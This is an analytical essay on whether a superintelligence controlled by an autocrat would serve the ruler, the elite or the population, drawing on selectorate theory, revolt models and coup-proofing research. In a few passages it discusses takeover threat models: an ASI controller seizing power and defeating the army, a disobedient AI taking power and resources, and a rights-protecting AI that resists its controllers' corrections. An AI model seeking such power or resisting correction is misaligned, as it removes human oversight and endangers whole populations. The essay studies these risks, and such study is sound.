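# Whose interests a superintelligence would serve under authoritarian control

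## The question, the three parties and what it means to serve them

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy, science and weapons design. An autocracy is a state in which voters cannot remove the rulers through free and fair elections. Suppose an autocratic state controls a superintelligence that follows the orders it receives. The gains could go to the ruler, to the officials, officers and owners around the ruler, or to the people at large.

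The question concerns most of humanity. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025 in *Democracy Report 2026*, and found that 74% of the world's people, about 6 billion, live in the autocracies. These include India and Indonesia, which hold multiparty elections, so the figures depend on how autocracy is defined. About 2.3 billion people live in countries the report classes as closed autocracies.

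There is no public evidence that anyone has built a superintelligence, but AI has come a long way towards one. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, recalled that the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent, while those of early 2025 outscored PhD-level experts on hard science questions. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. Nobody has yet seen a ruler govern with a superintelligence, so all the evidence on what would happen is indirect.

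### Ruler, elite and population

The ruler is the person, or the few people acting together, whose orders the superintelligence follows. The elite are the officials, officers, security chiefs and owners whose support keeps an autocrat in office today. The population is everyone else in the state.

The line between ruler and elite depends on the kind of autocracy. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It identifies each regime's "leadership group", the small group that makes the most important decisions, and then considers how far its members can restrain the leader. Under personal rule they hardly can, and Qaddafi in Libya and Saleh in Yemen had wide discretion over policy. Under military rule fellow officers have more power to restrain a leader, even where the formal institutions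 look the same. A ruling party can also restrain a leader. In a monarchy power stays in a family, though the last Shah of Iran made the basic decisions on politics, foreign policy and oil with a few advisers he chose himself. These differences also affect everyday policy. *How Dictatorships Work*, also by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, cites Saudi Arabia, China and Argentina under the 1976–1983 junta as three autocracies that made decisions in quite different ways.

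The ruler is whoever can give the superintelligence orders. If every member of a junta must approve each important instruction, the ruler is the whole committee. If only one general holds the access codes, that general is the ruler and the others have become part of the elite, regardless of the constitution. It also matters whether the machine obeys a person or an office. When assassins killed President Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, succeeded him and the same leadership group stayed in power. Mubarak would have inherited a machine that obeyed the president, but no one could have commanded a machine that obeyed only Sadat.

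### Three meanings of "serving"

A machine can serve somebody's interests in several senses. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six goals designers might give an AI: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, well-being, or moral values. For the politics of an autocracy, these six reduce to three.

- **Following orders.** The machine does what a person tells it to do. A sensible version reads the order in the light of what the person meant. Gabriel's warning case is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and got exactly that.
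- **Raising welfare.** The machine makes a person's life go better, judged by such things as health, security, education, autonomy and relationships.
- **Acting on values.** The machine does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

A machine may serve different people depending on whether serving them means following their orders, raising their welfare or acting on their moral beliefs. An ageing ruler who wrongly fears a coup might order the machine to close the rural hospitals and spend the money on the officer corps. If the machine complies, it follows the ruler's orders but raises the officers' welfare, since they get richer and the ruler gains nothing from preventing a coup that was never coming. If the villagers' moral beliefs had guided the machine, it would have kept the hospitals open.

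Welfare needs an objective measure here, because contentment is an unreliable sign of it. Gabriel, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, notes that people who have had little all their lives often come to want little. A population could therefore report that it is satisfied with its rulers and still be badly off.

Giving an AI values also raises the question of whose values they are. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether an AI should heed its user alone or other people too, and cites the view of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that society should set broad bounds within which users choose freely. In an autocracy, the ruler would both set the bounds and be the user. An AI with firm moral values might therefore hold the ruler's values and act on them even where the ruler has given no order.

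### Obedience, and what happens without it

An obedient superintelligence carries out its controller's instructions, whatever they are, while a value-aligned one acts on moral values of its own and may refuse its controller. The word "alignment" by itself can be misleading, since many researchers use it to mean obedience.

Some developers already want their systems to refuse some requests. In guidance published in January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". It also tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight. The guidance's absolute prohibitions limit Claude's own actions and don't give it a general duty to stop others. The guidance therefore describes a system between the two types, one that may decline to take part in a coup but would not normally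 fight one.

The question of which people an autocrat's superintelligence would serve arises only if the machine obeys. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) explains why. An AI that reliably pursues its controllers' goals gives them unparalleled power, including the power to subjugate everyone else. An AI that does not pursue their goals is useless for setting up a dictatorship, because the would-be dictator cannot get it to carry out the plan. It may also be a threat to the ruler, since power and resources help with almost any goal, and an AI with goals of its own would have a reason to take both from everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find this argument credible but do not regard it as established. Critics reply, for instance, that a moderate amount of power might serve most goals as well as an extreme amount. If the argument is right, a disobedient superintelligence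 may serve no human party, a danger that Chinese state bodies have themselves warned about.

Legal scholarship approaches the problem through punishment. Licences, liability and sanctions all presume that the state can compel obedience, and *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that a true superintelligence might elude them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because the threats and forced confessions they usually rely on do not work on machines. This is a real objection to assuming that a superintelligence would obey, but it has little force once obedience is granted, because a ruler has no need to threaten a machine that already obeys.

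Rulers will try to get a superintelligence that serves them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that states will demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Whether engineers can build such an AI is unsettled.

### Why rulers have needed other people

No autocrat has yet ruled alone. In *Reflections on Violence*, the philosopher Arendt (1969) argued that no government has ever rested on violence alone, because the people who wield the weapons must first be willing to obey. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Slaveholders, always outnumbered by their slaves, depended more on solidarity with one another than on better weapons. Her most telling example is from 1968, when the French student revolt shook the state and President de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals. He had to win their support with concessions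 because, Arendt argued, commands were not enough.

She allowed one exception. Robot soldiers, which would "eliminate the human factor completely", could let one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased.

A ruler needs more than soldiers. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might seize power with advanced AI, adds the civil servants who carry out a government's decisions. Workers produce the goods, and taxpayers fund the treasury. All of these people have leverage, meaning they can make a ruler worse off by withholding work, taxes, military service or support. This leverage is often weak, since strikers risk prison and deserters risk death, but it still gives a ruler some reason to keep soldiers paid and workers healthy.

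The drone was the first serious test of Arendt's exception. In *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2013), Roger Berkowitz noted that people must still build, program and maintain drones, so no tyrant is fully autonomous. He found only modest comfort in this, because a programmer or an electrician can justify the job more easily than a soldier who has to fire on a crowd. A superintelligence with enough robots would remove even the tyrant's dependence on these workers, since it could build, program and maintain the drones itself.

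MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that dictators today rely on a coalition of supporters who can abandon or overthrow them, and that these supporters would lose that option if AI that obeyed the dictator performed the key functions of the state and drones and robots made up the army and police. The state could also become less dependent on taxpayers. If labour's share of income shrank far enough, most income would come from capital and land, and a state that owned both would have little need to tax anyone.

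All this assumes very large numbers of robots, as well as mines, factories and power stations that run without people. A superintelligence could design them, but building them would take physical work. A ruler could therefore have a superintelligence for years and still depend on human workers, and bargains struck in that period might matter a good deal.

### Dictatorship by default

In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, Michael Dickens extends the reasoning to every state, including democracies. He assumes that whoever controls an artificial superintelligence (ASI) can defeat any opposition. He imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first one and that the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president sends the army to capture the data centres, and the superintelligence defeats it. Congress orders the agency to hand over control, but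 the agency refuses, and Congress has even less recourse than the president. Civil liberties then last only as long as the controller allows them. To support the claim that the superintelligence would defeat the army, Dickens relies on writers who fear a machine that disobeys humans. Their arguments apply here because the balance of force is the same whoever gives the orders. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar danger under the name "snap coups".

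Dickens sees two ways to avoid this outcome but trusts neither. AI might improve slowly, with control widely spread at every step and no new generation strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the superintelligence might protect liberal democracy and refuse orders to violate people's rights. But it would then have to resist its controllers' attempts to change it, so they could not correct a mistake in its design.

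One reader of the essay objected that the United States has had the atomic bomb for decades and remains a democracy. The comparison is weak, because a bomb cannot arrest people, collect taxes or run a ministry, so presidents have still needed people who can. Another reader expected several superintelligences, which might check one another. This is a better objection to Dickens's forecast of a global dictatorship, but it applies less within an autocracy, where the ruler has strong reasons to prevent a second superintelligence. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that the wider literature, which includes such forecasts, underestimates the institutions that have enabled liberal societies to outlast earlier predictions of crisis. That may be true, but autocracies lack most of those institutions.

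If the argument is right, a state that is already autocratic would lose whatever informal checks remain. The machine could also change who rules. A security chief or a chief engineer might gain control, with the president reduced to a figurehead or worse. The argument identifies who could decide how everyone else lives, but it doesn't address the central question of what they would choose.

### Three possible answers

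The superintelligence might serve the ruler alone. Once machines fight, police, administer and produce, officers and owners have as little to offer the ruler as farm labourers do, and an AI workforce loyal to the ruler could replace them all. Everyone else would then depend on the ruler's goodwill. On this view, today's elites would be foolish to help build the system, though each might still do so for fear of being left behind.

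A superintelligence might instead serve the ruler and the elite. A party or junta may keep joint control of it, or the members of either may secure their shares while the ruler still needs them. Selectorate theory, an account of whom leaders must reward to stay in power, predicts that in ordinary autocracies a leader who depends on few backers will reward them at everyone else's expense. It is much less clear whether this prediction holds as the number of necessary backers falls towards zero.

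The population might gain as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could create enough wealth to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy, and a ruler that rich could be generous while giving up almost nothing. A ruler might also care about the people, want their admiration, or see less reason to repress them once no revolt could succeed. These motives don't depend on the people having leverage over the ruler, so nobody could hold the ruler to them. How reliable they are depends partly on human character, and there is evidence on how people with secure power have treated those who could neither help nor harm them.

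## What political economy predicts for the population

Political economists try to explain how rulers treat their people by assuming that rulers want to stay in power, not that they are kind or cruel. They then work out whom a ruler has to satisfy and what that requires. Two of their models bear directly on the population. One concerns rivals who might lure away a ruler's supporters, and the other concerns crowds who might overthrow the whole regime. Neither model was designed for a ruler with a superintelligence, so the results below extrapolate a long way from both.

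### Buying supporters

Selectorate theory, set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow, 2003), describes any political system with two numbers. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone who could become one of the leader's essential supporters. The winning coalition, of size W, is the people whose support the leader needs. *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2010) gives typical values. A directly elected president needs half the voters, so W is S/2. A prime minister in a British-style parliament needs half the voters in half the districts, so W is S/4. A junta may need only a few senior officers.

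A leader can spend revenue on public goods, such as national defence or clean air, which benefit everyone, or on private rewards, such as padded contracts for cronies, which go only to members of the coalition that keeps the leader in power. A leader with ten supporters can make each of them rich. The same money divided among ten million supporters would give each of them almost nothing, so a leader who needs ten million supporters wins more support by spending it on public goods. People outside the coalition receive only the public goods, so they do better under a leader who needs many supporters.

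A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the budget is 100 and a unit of public goods costs 10. Each coalition member values the leader's policy at √x + √g, where x is the amount of public goods and g is the member's private reward, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The leader chooses x and g to maximize this value within the budget 10x + Wg = 100, where W is the number of coalition members.

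One more unit of money spent on public goods adds 1/(20√x) to each member's satisfaction. Spent on private rewards, it adds 1/(2W√g), because W people share it. The best mix makes these amounts equal, so g = 100x/W². Given the budget, the leader therefore spends a share W/(100 + W) of it on public goods.

| Coalition size W | Share spent on public goods | Public goods x | Private reward g for each member |
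|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 9.1 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.9 | 91 |

A farmer outside the coalition gets ten times as much from the leader who needs 100 supporters as from the leader who needs one.

In this example the leader spends the whole budget, but in the full theory the leader spends only enough to beat a challenger and keeps the rest. University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of teaching slides, gives a simple version. The challenger cannot say in advance who will belong to the new coalition, so anyone who defects has only a W/S chance of a place in it. Suppose a country has 1,000 citizens, a selectorate of 500, a budget of 200, and a single possible public good that costs 100 and is worth 1 to each citizen, or ten times its price in total. A leader who needs 200 supporters provides the good and keeps 60. A leader who needs 50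 doesn't provide it, pays supporters 60 in total and keeps 140. A leader who needs 5 pays them 6 in total and keeps 194.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, found that public goods and freedoms decline the longer a leader stays in power, while private rewards make up a growing share of what the leader hands out. That is a bad sign for people whose ruler can never lose office. But the 2003 book, which attributes to coalition size most of the effects that others attribute to democracy, has a statistical flaw. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) showed that its method suffers from omitted variable bias, meaning that coalition size may be credited with the effects of something the analysis left out. The Soviet Union is one awkward case for the theory, because a small circle chose its leaders,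 yet the state ran free hospitals and universities. The state also needed healthy workers and trained engineers, a motive that the worked example above leaves out.

### When nobody has to be bought

As W falls towards zero, so does the share W/(10 + W). But the formula describes the best way to please supporters, so it does not show that a ruler who needs none, because he has a superintelligence, would provide no public goods. Every possible budget would keep such a ruler in power, so the theory cannot predict whether he would spend on hospitals or palaces. That would depend only on his own wishes.

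In the Chicago version, a leader with no coalition would keep all the money, but this prediction depends entirely on the assumption that leaders enjoy unspent money. The assumption hardly matters when the coalition is large, because competition forces the leader to spend anyway.

Even a selfish ruler has some use for public goods, because the ruler breathes the same air as everyone else. Suppose state spending has to satisfy only the ruler, so that W is 1 and public goods get 9% of the budget. If the superintelligence raises the budget from 100 to 10,000, that 9% buys about 91 units of public goods, ten times what the leader with 100 supporters provided from the old budget. The population could therefore have cleaner air and fewer epidemics than before, even with a tiny share of the state's spending.

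Self-interest gives a ruler reason to provide public goods only when the ruler cannot keep the benefits private. A ruler has a selfish reason to control epidemics everywhere, because disease is hard to keep out of the palace, but can easily build a hospital that treats only the ruler's family. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects many public goods to become "club goods", which a small clique produces for itself. His examples include research on genetic engineering and ageing.

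### The price of preventing a revolution

People outside the coalition can still revolt. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that nineteenth-century European elites shared wealth and votes because they feared revolution. In a simplified version of their reasoning, citizens revolt if they would have more after a revolution than their income plus whatever the ruler gives them.

Suppose the country produces 100 and the citizens earn 40. A revolution would destroy 40% of output and give the citizens the remaining 60. To prevent it, the ruler must transfer 20 to them. If a revolution would destroy 60% of output or more, the citizens could not gain by revolting, and the ruler need not transfer anything.

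If machines now do all the work, output is still 100 but the citizens earn nothing. They have less to lose, so the ruler must pay them 60 to prevent the same revolution. If surveillance and armed drones make revolution impossible, the ruler doesn't have to pay them anything, whatever they earn.

| | Citizens earn 40 | Citizens earn 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolution would destroy 40% of output | Transfer 20, total 60 | Transfer 60, total 60 |
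| Revolution would destroy 60% of output | Transfer 0, total 40 | Transfer 40, total 40 |
| Revolution is impossible | Transfer 0, total 40 | Transfer 0, total 0 |

In this model, citizens end up with nothing only if they lose both their jobs and the power to revolt. If they lose only their jobs, the regime still has to pay them enough in transfers to prevent a revolt. If they lose only the power to revolt, they still earn wages.

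The table also shows that automation gives the ruler more reason to invest in repression. While citizens earn 40, the ruler saves 20 by making a 40% revolution impossible. Once they earn nothing, the ruler saves 60, so mass unemployment triples the reward for building a robot police force. Greater wealth also increases the reward. If the superintelligence raised output to 10,000, the ruler would have to pay 6,000 to prevent the revolution and would willingly spend a large part of that on drones instead.

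Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied how leaders respond to the threat of revolution. A leader can provide more public goods, or cut the ones that help people organise, such as a free press and the right to assemble. People who cannot communicate freely are less productive, so these cuts reduce tax revenue. They do little harm to a leader who relies on rents, meaning state income such as oil revenue that does not depend on the population's work. The theory predicts that leaders with small coalitions and plenty of such income will usually cut freedoms. In their tests, leaders with oil or foreign aid were the best equipped to survive revolutionary threats.

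Income from machines would not depend on the population's work either. If the theory is right, freedom would be in most danger during the years when machines already fund the state but people could still overthrow it. Once they no longer could, the ruler would have less to gain from censorship but might keep it out of habit, vanity or caution.

The simple revolt condition leaves out time. A ruler can stop the payments once the crowds have gone home. Acemoglu and Robinson saw the vote as a way to make the promise of payments last, because citizens kept that power after the threat of revolt had passed. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced electoral reform in Britain, reportedly said that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". This problem is worst for a population that is about to lose its leverage. The ruler could promise everyone a pension for life, but nobody could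 enforce the promise once revolt became impossible. Elections would help only if the winner also took control of the superintelligence.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, however, von Knebel (2026) reviewed the research on why democracy arose and judged it unlikely that fear of revolt was the main cause. Countries where more citizens own guns are not much more likely to be democracies. Libya had 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but Qaddafi's opponents needed NATO's air force to remove him. Von Knebel gives more weight to rulers' need for mass armies, for taxes to pay for wars, and for educated workers.

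Gun ownership is a poor measure of revolutionary power, since regimes also fall when workers strike or soldiers change sides. Whether rulers made concessions because they feared revolt or because they needed soldiers and engineers matters mainly during the transition to superintelligence. If they made them out of need, the population's position would weaken as soon as machines could do those jobs, even if revolt was still possible. Once a superintelligence had enough robots, rulers would have neither reason to make concessions.

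### When machines work, pay and fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how states could stop needing people. If AI produced most of a country's output and tax revenue, the government would gain much less from schools and universities. Autocracies would also lose one route to democracy. Rulers in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which Kulveit and colleagues consider a substantial cause of the move to democracy two generations later.

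Arendt points out that a government depends on its soldiers' willingness to obey. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government that badly mistreats the communities its soldiers come from risks a coup, or soldiers who stand aside while others overthrow it. Replacing soldiers with machines would weaken both restraints. AI might also predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government.

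Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI progresses gradually. In their scenario, competition drives firms and states to hand more and more decisions to AI until humans, presumably including rulers, lose influence. If a superintelligence obeys the ruler, the ruler keeps control, so their argument applies only to the rest of the population, which loses its leverage to the ruler. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption is weak, since people who can see their leverage disappearing might use it. Electricians, for instance, could refuse to connect a new data centre, but in an autocracy they would risk prison, and they would have to act before the ruler could replace them.

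Carvalho is more pessimistic and expects a future elite with advanced AI to have no material interest in anyone else's health or welfare and no incentive to support a basic income. At the extreme, it might see no reason for the masses to exist. He contrasts this elite with feudal lords, who were brutal but needed peasants, stewards and blacksmiths and owed them protection in return. A rich family with advanced AI could turn its car factory into a robot factory and have the robots farm its land and clean its house. It would hardly need workers or customers, and it would pay little tax because it would sell almost nothing.

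He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic, and he chose the worst case deliberately. He assumes AI and robots that can replace almost all human work, and an elite so cut off that sympathy and national feeling no longer restrain it. He writes mainly about the United States and its allies and leaves China to specialists. Part of his argument concerns how democratic institutions might collapse, but an autocracy could reach the same result without that step.

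Drago and Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), named after the "resource curse" of countries that are rich in minerals but remain poor. They hold that states and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten their power, and that AI would weaken both reasons. They argue that the state will have no incentive to fund schools with human teachers, even though parents may well want them, as critics commonly point out. They also expect rivalry between states to discourage generosity, since a country that spends its AI revenue on a basic income could fall behind one that spends it on more AI.

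*The Intelligence Curse* acknowledges that fear of revolt has led some oil-rich monarchies to build welfare states. It argues that this probably would not protect anyone from an autocrat with advanced AI, because the ruler could return to repression at any time, would detect nearly every plot, and could defeat an uprising with cheap drones. But it accepts that the outcome is uncertain, since culture and institutions change slowly and abundance might keep people comfortable even without power. It also expects AI to advance gradually, with several rival powers. If one ruler's superintelligence defeated all rivals, the ruler would no longer be under pressure to save all output for competition.

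Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, are less one-sided. They assume AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks, which is well short of superintelligence. They borrow another idea from Acemoglu and Robinson, that freedom survives in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally strong. AI could push a country out of this corridor on either side. The state might monitor every street camera continuously and punish every minor offence, or private groups with powerful AI might hide their affairs so well that the state could no longer govern. The second outcome depends on citizens having powerful AI, which an autocrat would try to prevent.

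Bullock and colleagues also expect AI to make better officials in some respects. It could handle more cases at lower cost and take account of special circumstances that crude automatic rules miss. Kulveit and colleagues think an AI-run state might have less crime and less petty corruption. For a villager whose local official steals the food aid, having an obedient AI deliver it could matter more than any loss of political influence, but only if the ruler orders aid in the first place.

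Von Knebel assumes large-scale automation of labour and perhaps of the army, and lists several ways this could favour dictators. They would depend less on soldiers and educated workers, face fewer coups, and handle information better, which autocracies have long done badly. Better information could help or harm the population, because a ruler could use it to stop a famine sooner or to find a dissident sooner.

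Four of these five works predict that ordinary people will lose leverage, while Bullock and colleagues treat that as one of two opposite dangers. The agreement among the four is weaker evidence than it seems, because several draw on the same earlier research, especially Acemoglu and Robinson's, and none tests a prediction about superintelligence, which nobody can do yet. The claim about leverage is still well supported where the ruler alone controls the AI, because it follows almost directly from the assumption that machines can do the work. The claims about how rulers would then behave are much less well supported.

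### From neglect to harm

A ruler who no longer needs people has lost a reason to provide for them, but that alone is not a reason to hurt them. Autocrats usually harm people for a purpose. They jail strike leaders because strikes are costly, shoot protesters because protests spread, and force people to work because they want the work done. A ruler whom nobody could threaten, and who had a machine for every job, would lose these motives as well as the motive to build schools.

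The models therefore suggest that the ruler would be indifferent to the population. How bad that would be depends on whether people can live without the state's help. In the bottom right corner of the revolt table, citizens have nothing, so they would starve if the ruler did nothing. Real villagers with land, seed and tools might do better, because they could still grow food and trade with one another however good the ruler's robots were, but a family that rents a city flat and buys all its food would not have that option.

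Even the villagers would be safe only while nobody else wanted their land. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI-run industries could bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people could not afford necessities. An autocrat could take the land by decree instead of bidding for it. If the ruler wanted to build a solar farm where a village stood, losing the villagers' work and taxes would no longer be a reason to spare it, and the ruler could clear it without bearing them any ill will.

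Predicting deliberate mass killing, the endpoint that Carvalho considers, requires the further assumption that the ruler sees the people's continued existence as a significant cost or danger. The cost would be tiny relative to the output of a superintelligent economy, so the people's fate would depend largely on whether a ruler with nothing to fear would be generous. The danger is harder to dismiss, because a ruler who is 99% sure that no revolt could succeed may still worry about the other 1%, and would then keep a motive for repression even after the population had lost almost all its power.

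### What leverage might remain

Kulveit and colleagues note that people could share in growth by owning capital even as labour's share of income fell towards zero. Owning shares could protect millions of people in a country with independent courts, but in an autocracy the ruler's courts decide what those shares are worth. Owners who cannot strike, fight or vote cannot stop a confiscation, so property would give the population an income but no leverage.

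Consumers have power because they have money that sellers want, and most people earn that money by working. Household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy today, but a ruler whose factories can make whatever the ruler wants does not need customers. Drago and Laine suggest that the owners of such an economy might use it to colonise Mars or to live in luxury, and a boycott by people with no income would not affect either plan.

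Slow automation is a more promising source of leverage for the population, since the ruler would need human workers until there were enough robots. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete. They rise because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, as when a huge data centre can't run without a few electricians. Workers could therefore have the most bargaining power shortly before they lose it.

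Only the workers a ruler still needs would have bargaining power. A ruler who depends on 50,000 electricians and mechanics can pay them very well and ignore everyone else, as selectorate theory predicts for a small coalition. To help the whole population, these workers would have to demand something for people outside their own trades. Neglect could also begin years before the government could do without workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills as soon as they foresee automation, and a government might cut spending on schools for the same reason.

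### Idle citizens as a danger to the regime

One reason for hope is that a ruler may not survive the anger of millions of people with nothing to do. The revolt table supports this up to a point. Citizens without wages have less to lose by revolting, so the ruler must pay more to keep them quiet. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also found that revolutionary threats make autocrats more likely to lose office.

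Unemployment gives people more reason to revolt but takes away some of their means of doing so. Bullock and colleagues cite research by van Noort, who argued that a large manufacturing workforce makes mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. People who have lost their factory jobs can no longer halt production by striking, and they no longer meet at work every day. Carvalho adds that AI could supply almost unlimited virtual worlds, which might keep people too absorbed to protest.

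Much would depend on whether the ruler automated jobs or the police first. If jobs went first, the ruler would face a desperate population while human officers could still refuse to shoot. A careful ruler would avoid this by keeping people in work, or paying them well, until the robot police were ready. Generous treatment during those years would therefore be weak evidence of how the ruler meant to treat people afterwards.

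## What political economy predicts for the elite

Officers and ministers overthrow autocrats far more often than farm labourers do, so a ruler has to treat them better. Political economists have worked out in some detail what a ruler must give this elite to avoid being overthrown. Most of their results assume that the ruler needs people to command troops, give advice and run ministries, but an obedient superintelligence with enough robots could do all of that.

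### Why autocrats share power

Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) found that roughly two thirds of the autocrats who lost power between 1946 and 2008 did so by unconstitutional means. Regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those, and the rest fell to popular uprisings, foreign invasions and other causes. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* reports that since the Cold War, coups have removed a smaller share of autocrats and revolts a larger one. One reason is that military regimes, where coups are most common, made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but have since fallen to under 10%.

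No court can make a dictator keep a promise to his generals. He can use his position to take more than his share, perhaps by putting a cousin in charge of the palace guard or moving a rival's best regiment to the border. His allies can deter him only by threatening a coup. Svolik's earlier article, *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), showed that this contest can lead to two kinds of regime. In a contested dictatorship, the allies can still carry out the threat, so the leader goes on sharing power. In an established dictatorship, the leader has gathered so much power that his allies can no longer credibly threaten a coup.

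Parties, councils and legislatures make the bargain easier to keep. A minister who sees the budget every year will notice if his share shrinks, so it is harder for the ruler to cheat him and he has less reason to rebel over a rumour. But Boix and Svolik (2009) concluded in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that such institutions work only when the dictator's allies could credibly rebel. If machines made rebellion hopeless, a politburo might keep meeting but no longer restrain the ruler.

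### When rulers purge their allies

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers are more likely to purge the elite when a coup would probably fail than when a coup looks likely. Purges are usually public, so the victims' friends can strike back before the purge takes full effect. When President Obote of Uganda tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, most of the army stayed with Amin, who overthrew Obote in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, the army arrested the prime minister within 17 hours of the announcement that he had dismissed its chief.

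Sudduth's model has two periods. In the first, the ruler decides how severely to purge the elite, and the elite decides whether to strike back. In the second, the ruler offers the elite just enough to deter a coup. Suppose there are 100 units of wealth to divide, and a coup would destroy 20 of them. An elite with a 40% chance of success can expect 32 units from a coup (40% of the remaining 80), so the ruler has to offer it 32. The table applies the model to four situations.

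| Chance of a successful coup now | Chance next year without a purge | What happens | What the elite gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | The ruler purges until next year's chance is also 10% | 8 |
| 40% | 40% | No purge | 32 |
| 40% | 0% | The elite strikes at once | A gamble worth 32 |
| 0% | 0% | No purge | 0 |

In the first row the elite tolerates the purge because a coup now would also be worth only 8. The purge saves the ruler 24, so it is worthwhile if carrying it out uses up less than that. Sudduth tested the idea on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003 and found strong support for it. Purges were more likely just after a leader had taken power in a coup, when few officers were ready to try another. Purges are also common. The dataset introduced in *Purging Militaries* records 1,007 military purges under 566 leaders between 1965 and 2005.

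The last two rows show what the model implies for a ruler with a superintelligence. The model predicts that an elite expecting robot soldiers next year will attempt a coup now, while it might still succeed. It exaggerates this danger because it gives the ruler no way to pay the elite in the first period, whereas a real ruler could double the officers' salaries or hide the robot programme. Once a coup is impossible, the ruler pays the elite nothing but also has no reason to purge it. The elite would then be in the same position as the rest of the population, at the mercy of a ruler with no need to help or hurt it.

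### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to depose him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni argue that a regime that builds a strong military has to make concessions to it or risk a military dictatorship. A ruler can keep the army weak instead, but then it may lose to rebels or invaders.

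McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, think this reasoning overlooks the ruler's enemies. A general who seizes power has to face them himself, so a dangerous enemy makes the ruler's job less attractive. In their model, a loyal general keeps his privileges if the army defeats the enemy. A rebel general has to defeat the ruler's guards and then the enemy, and he incurs losses from the attempt itself.

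Suppose ruling is worth 1 to the general, his privileges are worth 0.5, staging a coup does him 0.1 worth of harm, and his army would beat the guards four times in five. If it would also beat the enemy four times in five, loyalty is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to him and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.54, so he rebels. If it would beat the enemy only one time in four, loyalty is worth 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.1, so he stays loyal.

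According to McMahon and Slantchev, the army becomes a danger to the ruler when it knows more about the enemy than he does. A ruler who overestimates the threat gives the general more troops than the threat requires, and the general can use them against the ruler. Even a superintelligence that only gave advice would help, because the ruler could then judge the threat as well as any general. But it might also deter every foreign enemy while human officers still commanded the troops, which, under the model, would make a coup more tempting.

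Soldiers can also betray a ruler by standing aside during an uprising. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that competent armies often survive a change of regime, so they have little reason to fight for a falling ruler unless the rebels threaten the whole elite. Obedient robots would have no privileges or careers to protect, so a ruler who had enough of them could make the army as strong as he liked without paying for its loyalty.

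### Loyal advisers and competent ones

Rulers face a similar problem with advisers. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed it in a 2011 paper on dictators and their viziers, which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. A clever vizier can tell when the ruler is weak, and therefore when he would gain by changing sides, while a duller one stays loyal and accepts lower pay because he lacks that judgement.

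McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers hire incompetent people on purpose. In their model, talent costs the ruler nothing extra but troops are expensive, so it is cheaper to appoint an able general and give him a smaller army. Their conclusion differs from Egorov and Sonin's partly because Egorov and Sonin define competence as the ability to judge the ruler's position, while McMahon and Slantchev define it as the ability to win battles.

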